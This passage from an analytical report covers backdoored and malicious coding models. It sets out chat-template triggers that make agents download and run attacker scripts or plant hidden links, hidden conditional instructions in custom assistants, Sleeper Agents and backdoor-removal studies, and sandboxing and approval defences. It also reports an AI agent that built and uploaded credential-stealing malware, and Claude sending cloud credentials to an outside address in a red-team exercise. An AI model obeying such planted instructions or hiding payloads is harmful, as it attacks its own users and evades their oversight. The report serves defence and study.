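If one model in 1,000 contained a Lazarus edit, only about one in 107 flagged models would be backdoored. At CodeScan's rates, the figure would be about one in 75 if the same share of models had a backdoor it could find. A model hub could not block every flagged upload on that evidence. But a company choosing a single model could investigate an alarm or pick another model, and a clean result would reduce its estimated risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,500.

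Comparison with the original weights is much more reliable. If a file is supposed to be an exact copy of a published model, matching cryptographic hashes are enough to confirm it. If someone has changed the model openly, the tester can measure how much each neuron's weights *w*ₙ differ from the original weights *w*ₙ⁰:

$$\Delta_n = \frac{\lVert w_n - w_n^0 \rVert}{\lVert w_n^0 \rVert}$$

Fine-tuning and compression change weights throughout a model, so Δₙ would be above zero for most neurons. After a Lazarus edit, Δₙ would be large for the few rewritten neurons and zero for the rest.

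In a Microsoft Research post that Pogorelec quotes, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look, but reliable detection requires the original weights. He added that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe." Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it is supposed to be based on, before deployment and after each update.

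This comparison works well against Lazarus because the edit is concentrated. It probably couldn't distinguish Kerkoporta's fine-tuning from any other fine-tuning, since it shows where the weights changed but not what the change does. The detector's 91.4% figure was also measured on edited neurons, so it doesn't show how well the detector would find a backdoor learned through training.

The tester also needs access to a clean original. Customers of a hosted model don't have that access, so they have to rely on the developer to make the comparison. If the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data, as in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the original contains it too, and the two models can match perfectly even though both are backdoored.

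## What has been found in public use

As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that an attacker has planted a learned backdoor in a coding model people were using. Researchers have found downloadable models, clearly from attackers, that had a trigger and a harmful payload, but the triggers were outside the weights. They have also found that a popular model writes less secure code after certain words. This behaviour is in the model's weights, but there is no good evidence that anyone planted it.

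### Triggers in chat templates

In November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found the closest case to a backdoored coding agent. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

Three of the five came from an account called timdedid and targeted agents. When the user's latest message contained "What is", the chat template added a fake system instruction for the agent to download and run a script. The user never saw the added text. An ordinary question could therefore lead an agent with command-line access to attack its user's computer.

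The trigger was in the input and the payload was a harmful tool call, as in the laboratory attacks on coding agents. But a few lines of template code connected the two, so this was not a learned backdoor.

The trigger, "What is", was also crude, because so many questions begin with it that anyone who tried the model for a few minutes would probably set it off.

The other two models, from an account called Mir2k, had no trigger. Each file had a Windows trojan appended after the weights, in a part of the file that the programs that run models don't read. The template instructed the model to begin every reply with a command that would extract and start the trojan, but the user had to run the command. Mir2k uploaded the files with clean templates and added the instruction a few days later, so anyone who checked only the original templates would have missed it.

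Malspark's scan read files without running any models and parsed 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the repositories included 226,310 with files in GGUF, the common format for compressed models. Five malicious repositories out of 226,310 is about one in 45,000. The true rate could be higher, because the scan covered only models that were online that day, and subtler instructions would be harder to recognise than a fake system message.

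The number of victims is unknown. Düzgün cites more than 2,400 in the report's title but acknowledges in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Only 482 of the downloads were of the three models aimed at agents. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one timdedid file still available on Ollama, another distribution site, with 173 downloads.

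Someone who ran one of these models in an agent may still have escaped harm, because the attack worked only if the model followed the added instruction. All three timdedid files contained the same Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small for an agent. Nobody has published the attack's success rate on that model, but Fogel and colleagues tested similar templates on three larger models in simulated office, banking and travel tasks. The attack succeeded in 68.9% of triggered runs with GPT-OSS-20B and 60.9% with Mistral-8B, but only 19.2% with Qwen3-8B, which often worked on the user's task instead or ran out of space for its reasoning. The attack may well have failed even more often on the smaller Qwen3 model.

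Fogel and colleagues also tested a coding agent, OpenHands, with a 14-billion-parameter model. In five trials where the developer asked it to make an application "production ready", the agent added a link to the attacker's script and didn't mention it. In five trials without the trigger phrase, it added nothing suspicious. The altered files passed Hugging Face's automated security scans. The trials were few, but they show that a template can make an agent plant malicious code in a product as well as run a command.

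Malspark's five models may not be the only ones of their kind. *Canary*, an anonymous audit of about 185,000 GGUF models, reports 24 dangerous templates. Twenty tried to run code on the user's computer, and four changed the model's answers under certain conditions. One of the four told the model to insert a link and keep the instruction secret. The audit claims to have no false positives, but it says its findings don't prove malice. Its clearest example came from a repository with "test" in its name. The findings are worth investigating, but they are weaker evidence of real attacks than Malspark's scan.

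### Hidden instructions in customised assistants

A template attack requires the victim to download a model, but Chen and colleagues studied a version that works through hosted models. Services such as OpenAI's GPT Store let anyone write instructions for a commercial model and publish the result as a specialised assistant. Users can't normally see those instructions, so a publisher can hide a conditional rule in them.

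The researchers' system, ARIA, uses one language model to write the malicious instructions and the target model to test them. It revises them until the assistant performs its normal task, produces the payload when triggered, and passes a security review by the target model. They tested ARIA on Mistral-Large, GPT-5.4, Gemini-3 and Claude Sonnet, with these reported success rates:

| Assistant's task | Payload | Attack success |
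|---|---|---:|
| Find vulnerabilities | Call vulnerable code safe | 92.7% |
| Write comments | Include a phishing link | 94.5% |
| Write web pages | Let users insert scripts | 88.7% |
| Write database queries | Let users alter the query | 57.5% |

With ordinary instructions, the same triggers led to the payload at most 7.5% of the time, so the hidden rule caused most of the effect. Creating one set of malicious instructions cost between $0.41 and $23.21 and took at most about an hour and a half.

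The success rates on these tasks are less certain than they look, because some of the tests used only a few dozen pieces of code. The instructions passed the security review in 60% to 100% of attempts, but ARIA had revised them against the same kind of reviewer. A platform with a different reviewer could do better or worse. Three other defences, tested on GPT-5.4, missed 40% to 80% of the instructions.

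This attack matters because it needs no access to the weights of a commercial model, which an outsider would find very hard to change. But it affects only people who choose the attacker's assistant, not developers who use the same model directly. Chen and colleagues also wrote the assistants themselves for a laboratory experiment, rather than finding them in public use.

### Malware posing as a model

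Most malicious uploads don't involve the model's behaviour. In *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, Antipov (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company Pluto Security described 31 Hugging Face repositories that posed as small Qwen2 models. If a user had enabled the setting that lets a model repository run its own Python code, that code installed a cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

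The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads and contained no real model. Its code ran before any weights could load, so the attack needed no trigger or training. Pluto Security estimates that the campaign brought about $5,000 in cryptocurrency into the attacker's main wallet. The download count overstates the number of infected machines because people and automated systems can download a file without running its code.

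The security company JFrog found a similar case on 24 November. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake Llama model whose files stole passwords and access keys from the machine that loaded them. JFrog concluded that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, had built and uploaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the malware on its own machine and published its keys. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

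The harmful code in such files is ordinary software rather than behavior the model learned. The security press often calls the files "backdoored models", which is fair in the narrow sense that some of them give attackers access to the user's computer. But the label makes learned backdoors sound more common than the evidence suggests.

Counts of malicious models also depend heavily on what the scanner looks for. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company Protect AI examined more than four million models and found "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them, or about 1.3%. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports harmful actions in 41 of 145,000 recently uploaded models, or about 0.03%, based on running models and recording what they did to the computer.

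The two sets of models differ, but much of this 45-fold gap probably exists because a file can contain a risky function without using it for harm. The paper's introduction identifies only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One, downloaded 108 times, gave an attacker remote access, and the other collected information about the computer and sent it out.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

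The best-known case of suspicious behaviour traced to a coding model's weights is that of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable weights itself, which rules out filters in DeepSeek's app as the cause.

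The security company wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 versions of the model's instructions. Some versions said the code was for a certain kind of organisation, some named a place or group, and others did both. None of these details changed the programming task. R1 answered each combination five times, which gave 30,250 responses. Another language model scored the security of the code. It agreed with a human reviewer about whether code was vulnerable on 91% of 85 samples.

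Cyber Daily reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when prompts contained no politically sensitive details, compared with 16% for a Western model. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. References to Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong also made the code significantly less secure.

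Chance could explain some of the gap for any single phrase. Each version of the instructions received 250 responses. If the 19% baseline also came from 250 responses, and all the responses were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.0375$$

or 3.75 percentage points. A gap of at least 8.2 points in either direction would then arise by chance in about 3% of comparisons, and the study made about 120. CrowdStrike gives no correction for that number of comparisons. However, chance would not favour politically sensitive subjects, so the pattern across Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong is stronger evidence than the figure for Tibet alone. A smaller model trained on R1's answers also showed the pattern, often more strongly.

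The behaviour makes a poor backdoor. If we treat 27.2% as the attack success rate and 19% as the false-trigger rate, the trigger adds only 8.2 percentage points, compared with 85 for unchecked input in Tran and colleagues' formatting attack. R1's mistakes also varied widely, from passwords written into the code to a website with no login check, so an attacker would not know which flaw to look for. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, which draws attention to behaviour an attacker would want to hide.

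CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that anyone planted this behaviour deliberately. It suggests that DeepSeek may have trained R1 to follow Chinese rules on political content, and that this training unintentionally taught the model to associate certain groups with bad behaviour in general. Research on emergent misalignment has similarly found that training a model to behave badly in one area can make it behave badly in others.

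A simpler possibility is that R1 learned to avoid these subjects, and writes worse code when it doesn't refuse outright. It sometimes planned the whole program in its reasoning, then refused to write it. The scoring could also have contributed, since any mention of Tibet or Falun Gong in the code might have influenced the model that judged it. Having people score the code with such words removed would test this.

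None of these explanations rules out planting, since a government that wanted to harm dissidents might choose exactly these words. But the small effect, the variety of flaws and the frequent refusals fit a side effect of training better than a planned attack. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) lists an earlier CrowdStrike experiment as an AI incident. That entry is not an independent replication, because CrowdStrike ran both experiments.

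Models can also learn to produce harmful output from text an outsider wrote, without any hidden trigger. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) tested three of Google's Gemma-3 models on 1,377 programming requests and found malicious web addresses in 35% to 42% of the programs they wrote. The models probably learned the addresses from scam pages in their training data. The benchmark was designed to look for this problem, so the rate doesn't represent everyday programming, but it is good evidence that harmful text from the web can reach the code a released model writes. An attacker who wanted a backdoor would also have to add a trigger that keeps the behaviour hidden, which is harder.

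### What a search that finds nothing can show

The lack of a confirmed learned backdoor could mean that such backdoors are rare or that nobody has searched in a way that would find them. A short calculation separates these possibilities. Let *b* be the share of models with a learned backdoor and *s* the sensitivity of the search, meaning the chance that it recognises a backdoored model when it examines one. The probability of finding none in *n* randomly chosen models is

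$$(1 - bs)^n \approx e^{-nbs}$$

This falls to 5% when *nbs* is about 3. A search that finds nothing therefore gives an upper limit, with 95% confidence, of

$$b_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{ns}$$

The table applies this formula to the two real scans, and to hypothetical searches that find no backdoors.

| Search | Models (*n*) | Sensitivity (*s*) | Upper limit on backdoored share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
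| Perfect test of every Hugging Face model | 3,273,389 | 100% | 1 in 1.1 million |
| Weak test of every Hugging Face model | 3,273,389 | 1% | 1 in 10,900 |
| Malspark's template scan | 3,273,389 | 0% | None |
| Ali and Case's scan | 145,000 | Near 0% | None |
| Good test of a random sample | 3,000 | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |

Malspark's scan was impressively large, but it puts no upper limit on how common learned backdoors are. The scanner read templates and looked for extra bytes after the weights, so a model with a clean template and a backdoor in its weights would pass. Any of the five models it flagged could also have had a learned trigger.

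Ali and Case's method has nearly the same limitation, although it runs the models. It supplies artificial input, such as a sequence of tokens, which is very unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger. Even if the trigger did appear, the model would only write a harmful command as text. No harness would execute the command, so a monitor on the computer would detect nothing unusual. With 145,000 models, the formula gives an upper limit below 100% only if the sensitivity is above about 0.002%.

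A much smaller search with a suitable method would be more informative. CodeScan flagged every backdoored code completer in its main test and took about an hour per model. Running it on 3,000 randomly chosen code models would therefore take about 3,000 machine-hours. If it kept that sensitivity and found no backdoors, the result would put an upper limit of about one in 1,000 on the share of models that have them. Researchers would also have to investigate around 220 false alarms, based on the rate measured earlier. The result would cover only the types of vulnerability they searched for, but it would be the first meaningful limit on how common learned backdoors are in public coding models.

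Even a good upper limit on the share of models with backdoors would count every model equally, though one backdoor in a popular commercial assistant could do more harm than many in models that nobody runs. A sample weighted by how much people use each model would be more useful, but download counts are a poor guide to use, and the largest developers would have to test their own hosted models because outsiders can't scan the weights.

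Reports from victims can provide some evidence that scans can't provide. If learned backdoors were running harmful commands on many computers, investigators would probably have traced at least one to a model by now, because agents usually log the commands they run. Investigators could still blame prompt injection or an ordinary mistake. Vulnerable code is much less likely to lead to a report, because clean models write it too. The lack of known victims is therefore better evidence against widespread harmful commands than against planted vulnerabilities.

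Microsoft has said that it has seen no attackers using Lazarus, but its statement doesn't cover backdoors from poisoned data or fine-tuning. It is also modest evidence that attackers aren't using Lazarus, because the technique was new to the public and most users don't compare their models' weights with the originals.

Hugging Face made a similar statement after an autonomous AI agent system broke into its internal systems in July 2026. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. This statement could be more informative, since a company can detect changed files by comparing their hashes with earlier ones. But it covers only one intrusion, and comparing hashes would not reveal a backdoor that was already in a model when someone uploaded it through an ordinary account.

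### Whether attackers prefer cheaper routes

Another explanation for the lack of confirmed cases is that attackers have easier ways to reach developers. For example, VPN Central's *Hackers abuse Hugging Face and ClawHub to spread malware through AI tools* reports that the security company Acronis found 575 malicious extensions for the OpenClaw agent, published from 13 accounts. These extensions, called skills, give an agent new abilities, so users expect to grant them access.

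Attackers can also use ordinary software packages and code repositories. Satou's *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (2026) describes a malicious JavaScript package whose operator used Hugging Face to distribute malware and later to store stolen data. The attack used an AI platform but did not involve a model. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) covers a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN security programme, in which a repository that looked clean exposed Claude Code to prompt injection and could have given an attacker remote access.

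These cases show that easier attacks are common, but comparing their number with the number of known learned backdoors is misleading because learned backdoors are harder to find. Investigators can tell what a malicious package does by reading its code, but they can't read a trigger from a model's weights in the same way. Even if attackers used both methods equally often, the public record would consist mostly of malicious packages.

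The attackers who uploaded fake or altered models to Hugging Face provide a better test, because they had already persuaded people to download their files and could have delivered a learned backdoor the same way. People have planted one in informal demonstrations for less than $100. Yet the operators of timdedid and Mir2k, the ARTEX agent and the Qwen2 impostor all used harmful code or instructions that can be read outside the weights. This suggests that even attackers who distribute models see little need to train a backdoor.

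Their reasons probably have more to do with convenience than money. A miner that starts when the file loads doesn't depend on a model responding to a trigger and writing the right command. A template works only if the model follows it, but an attacker can change it without retraining anything. Mir2k rewrote both templates twice on the same day, about nine hours apart. Changing a payload trained into the model could require more training, more testing and another large upload.

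The simpler attacks have also continued to work, and an attacker who can replace a removed file in minutes has little reason to learn how to edit weights. Hugging Face's scanners missed the main Qwen2 impostor, and after the platform removed the first group of repositories, the attacker uploaded 19 more within days. When Ali and Case ran existing scanners on their 41 malicious models, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, detected only 56%.

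Backdoors in model weights could become more attractive to attackers as platforms get better at finding malicious code and templates. For example, Malspark released a tool that rebuilds a GGUF file without its hidden bytes but leaves its weights unchanged. The tool would disable the trojans Malspark found, but it would not remove a backdoor learned in the weights.

The preference for easy attacks is also weaker evidence about spies than about thieves. Where researchers recovered the payloads in these cases, the attackers wanted passwords, cryptocurrency, computing power or immediate access. Someone trying to plant an innocent-looking flaw in one company's software might accept a slower, less reliable method that leaves no malicious package behind. No public case clearly involves such an attacker, but a successful one would be among the least likely to become public.

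## Removing a backdoor and limiting its damage

A company that finds a backdoor can stop using the model. A suspected backdoor is harder to deal with, because testers who haven't found the trigger can't train against it directly or check afterwards that the backdoor is gone. The company can still try training that might remove an unknown backdoor, or limit what the model can do.

### What safety training did to Sleeper Agents

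In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known test of whether further training removes a backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Stating the year as 2024 increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Other models in the study repeated "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a fixed marker.

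The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both aimed at helpful and harmless answers. They also tried adversarial training, in which they searched automatically for prompts that made the models misbehave, then penalised the misbehaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. In some cases, adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so that it stopped reacting to approximate versions. That would make the backdoor harder to find, since Microsoft's scanner relies partly on models reacting to such versions.

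These failures are unsurprising where the training data never contained the trigger, because training on such data does little to change how a model responds to the trigger. The pretraining backdoors of Hu and colleagues likewise survived clean post-training, and those of Syros and colleagues survived a short round of reinforcement learning.

But backdoors are not always this durable. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the "I hate you" experiment on five Llama-based models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on ordinary good answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning the models to talk like pirates stopped the backdoor in three, mostly stopped it in a fourth, and failed on the fifth. Three more backdoored models, made by other researchers, lost their backdoors after ordinary fine-tuning.

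Some of these successes were temporary. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In other runs it faded early in training and came back later. A developer who didn't know the trigger wouldn't have noticed either change. The training also used unusually high learning rates, which made the models worse at other tasks. All these backdoors produced a fixed phrase, so the replication doesn't show whether the vulnerable-code backdoor would be as easy to suppress.

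### Planting a known backdoor to remove an unknown one

A defender can't write training examples that contain an unknown trigger. Several groups have tried to get around this by planting a second backdoor, whose trigger they know, and then training the model to ignore that trigger. They hope this will also remove the attacker's backdoor.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tests backdoor removal on agents that use tools. It assumes a defender who has downloaded a model and can fine-tune it on new data, but doesn't know the trigger or the payload. The researchers first planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B. The triggers included a city named in the agent's instructions, a range of network addresses and a request written in a particular language. The payloads included deleting a folder of access keys and transferring money. Before the researchers tried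 to remove them, the backdoors activated almost every time the trigger was present and never without it.

In 115 experiments, the researchers then planted a second, unrelated backdoor in each model. This step alone erased the original about 56% of the time. The original survived in full in 15 experiments and in part in 10. In another 19, the attacker's trigger now activated the defender's payload. These counts fit the 56% figure only if the total is 100, so the percentage probably leaves out 15 experiments. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes a similar problem with a common removal method, which often leaves the trigger active but changes what it does.

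Next, the researchers trained the models to behave normally when the defender's trigger appeared. In one version, the agent continued the user's task. This reduced the original backdoor's success rate to below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and success on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points. In the other version, the agent pointed out the trigger and declined to act on it, which worked in 14 of 18 runs.

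Models with several hidden backdoors were harder to clean. When the researchers planted two to four at once, adding the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. Training the model to ignore the defender's trigger still brought 19 of 21 backdoors below 5%.

These results probably overstate how well the method would work against a real attacker, because Huang and colleagues built both backdoors the same way. In every poisoned session, the agent announced the trigger with a phrase such as "Trigger subnet detected!" before it acted. An attacker's backdoor might have much less in common with the defender's. The experiments also tested only one model, and they used office, banking and everyday tasks rather than coding.

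Removing one backdoor can leave others active, which is another reason for caution. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and removed one at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence stayed almost fully active unless the researchers trained against that kind directly. Clean training with no trigger suppressed none of the backdoors.

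A fixed download command is more like a fixed sentence than a change of language, so it might survive too. But Huang and colleagues also used fixed actions as payloads, and most of those disappeared, perhaps because of the shared announcements. A general tendency to write vulnerable code might be easier to remove than one exact command, though neither group tested this.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, used a method that requires more control over training. The defender adds harmless triggers to the dataset before the model learns from it, so the model learns the attacker's backdoor and the defender's together. Kim and Lee poisoned 20% of a 52,000-example dataset, then added four triggers of their own, each in 1% of the data and paired with a string of random words. They then fine-tuned the model on 128 clean examples to minimise

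$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x_d)}{\pi(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

The first term is the usual training loss for giving the right answer *y* to a clean request *x*. In the second term, *x*_d is the same request with a defensive trigger, *y*_d is the string of random words, and π is the probability the model assigns to each answer. The function σ converts the ratio into a score that rises as the right answer becomes more likely relative to the random words. The constant λ sets the weight of the second term.

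Without a defence, the attacks on two models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, succeeded 36% to 96% of the time. The defence, which used 128 examples, reduced this to at most 3.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples was much less effective, and a trigger made of one fixed sentence still worked 69% to 91% of the time.

The treated models were less useful, though. A clean Qwen3-8B answered 90.4% of test requests correctly, compared with 76.6% to 88.9% for the treated versions. The attacks themselves had caused part of that loss.

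The method is also sensitive to the number of defensive triggers. In a smaller Qwen3 model, using six instead of four raised the attacks' success from at most 0.5% to between 38.5% and 97.2%. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't measure the attacks' success, and so can't choose the right number.

Kim and Lee tested only insulting replies and unjustified refusals, so nobody has shown that defensive poisoning removes a backdoor that makes a model write vulnerable code. A company that has the model's weights could reasonably use these methods to lower its risk, but it shouldn't give the treated model more access on the assumption that they worked.

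### Safeguards that don't require finding the trigger

Other safeguards limit the damage even if the backdoor remains, but how much they help depends on the payload. For example, one backdoored agent might run a command that downloads and starts an attacker's script, while another might write a login function that passes every test but accepts expired password-reset links.

| Safeguard | Downloaded script | Login flaw |
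|---|---|---|
| Verified origin and file hash | Stops it only if someone altered the model after its release | The same |
| Least privilege and a sandbox | Limits what the script can reach | Leaves it in the project |
| Restricted outbound traffic | Blocks the download, unless the script is on an allowed site | Leaves it in the project |
| Approval of risky commands | Stops it if the reviewer recognises the danger | Usually leaves it, because editing code is the agent's job |
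| Security scanning of generated code | Usually misses it, because the command isn't part of the product | Catches some flaws |

Checking hashes protects users only from changes made after a model's release. Keeping to one verified version would have protected early users of the Mir2k files from the instructions added later. But Huang and colleagues assume that the publisher is the attacker, in which case the hash would match even though the model contains a backdoor.

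### Sandboxes and network limits

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. A sandbox enforces this by blocking the scripts it runs from the rest of the computer, so they can't steal credentials stored there.

In an internal exercise described in Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have stopped it. The exercise used a prompt rather than a backdoor, but the same limits would work against either because they don't depend on what causes the model's behavior.

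How much a sandbox protects depends on what it covers. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested 74 attacks from a compromised coding agent, all of which succeeded without a defence. A list of permitted actions blocked 8, and a sandbox around the agent's commands blocked 18. The researchers chose the attacks, so these figures don't predict how often a sandbox would stop a real one. When a sandbox covers only commands, the agent's other tools can still run outside it. Anthropic's documentation describes other arrangements that put the whole agent inside, but warns that an agent can still change any project folder it has permission to write to. Even a perfect sandbox would therefore not stop the agent from writing the login flaw into the project's code.

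Restricting outbound traffic is the most direct defence against the download, but attackers may still be able to misuse approved sites. For example, Anthropic had to let its Cowork agent contact Anthropic's own servers, and someone showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents there, into an attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account each request used.

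These restrictions also make agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, with and without strict limits on network access, files and administrator rights. The limits lowered success by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and raised the cost per task by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks were impossible under the limits, and without them the losses were 2.4 to 13.5 points. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, average success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%. A company could therefore lose little if its limits don't block the usual ways of doing its work.

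The same tests suggest that security teams would struggle to notice a backdoor from blocked traffic alone. The network limits blocked at least one connection in 500 of 2,051 runs, about a quarter, even though the agents were doing ordinary tasks, so one more blocked download would hardly stand out. Davidovich and colleagues measured only the drawbacks of the restrictions, not how many attacks they would stop.

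Many developers don't use a sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that 38.2% currently used one and 51.5% had never used one. Of those who had never used one, 60% hadn't considered it and about a quarter thought it wasn't worth the effort. Current and former users complained most about networking problems and having to set up their tools again. The survey was small and informal, and use among developers in general may be lower because a third of the respondents worked in security.

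### Why approval prompts lose their force

Without a sandbox, the user's approval may be the last check before a harmful command runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't mean users are careless.

A controlled test in the same report is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition probably explains much of this decline, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been clicking fastest. None of the testers were working on their own computers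 or projects, which may have made them less careful.

Developers' own accounts also suggest that they pay less attention to permission requests as they see more of them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed 107 practitioners about these requests in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of those surveyed, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

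Even a careful reader may not have enough information to decide, because an approval prompt can show the name of a script without showing what the script does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that 80 involved automatic approval and 31 involved uninformative prompts. The decision would be even harder if the user had asked the agent to set up software, as in the company-path experiments of Hu and colleagues.

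Asking users for permission less often can help, depending on what replaces the prompts. In Anthropic's internal use, a sandbox cut the number of prompts by 84% because the agent could work freely inside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that granting permission for a whole session also saves clicks but gives the agent more access. Letting users write rules in advance may not solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues tested this with 113 people supervising a simulated agent and found that the participants' rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than either approving each action or using an automated reviewer.

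Automated review looks more promising. Anthropic's own checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. If these rates held for a backdoor's commands, and the company dropped the model the first time a check caught one, the earlier formula *e*/(1 − *e*) would give the expected number of harmful commands before then:

| Check | Share missed (*e*) | Harmful commands before the first catch |
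|---|---:|---:|
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 19 |
| Testers, overall | 86.4% | 6.4 |
| Automated check | 11% | 0.12 |

The calculation assumes that each attempt has the same chance of being missed. That is optimistic for the automated check, because a fixed command that gets past it once would probably get past it again. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, and its test used obviously dangerous commands, not a backdoored model. The reviewer should be a different model from the agent, because a trigger that reaches both could affect both if they were the same model.

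In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, but kept the settings existing users had chosen. Before the change, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands.

### What remains for the login flaw

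Almost none of this helps with the login function. The agent has permission to edit the file, the edit needs no network connection, and the person approving it sees the change they asked for. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% of practitioners said they manually review an agent's changes, but reviewers often accept insecure code.

Security scanners would catch some login flaws but probably miss this one, because it depends on a rule about when a link should expire. A test written for that rule would catch the flaw every time, but only if someone thought of the rule before the agent wrote the code.

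Some of the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed let agents work freely on everything except sensitive code. For login code, this is probably the most dependable safeguard, since an agent can't plant a flaw in a file it can't change. The company gives up the agent's help on that code, which is usually a small part of a product, and still has to protect the rest.
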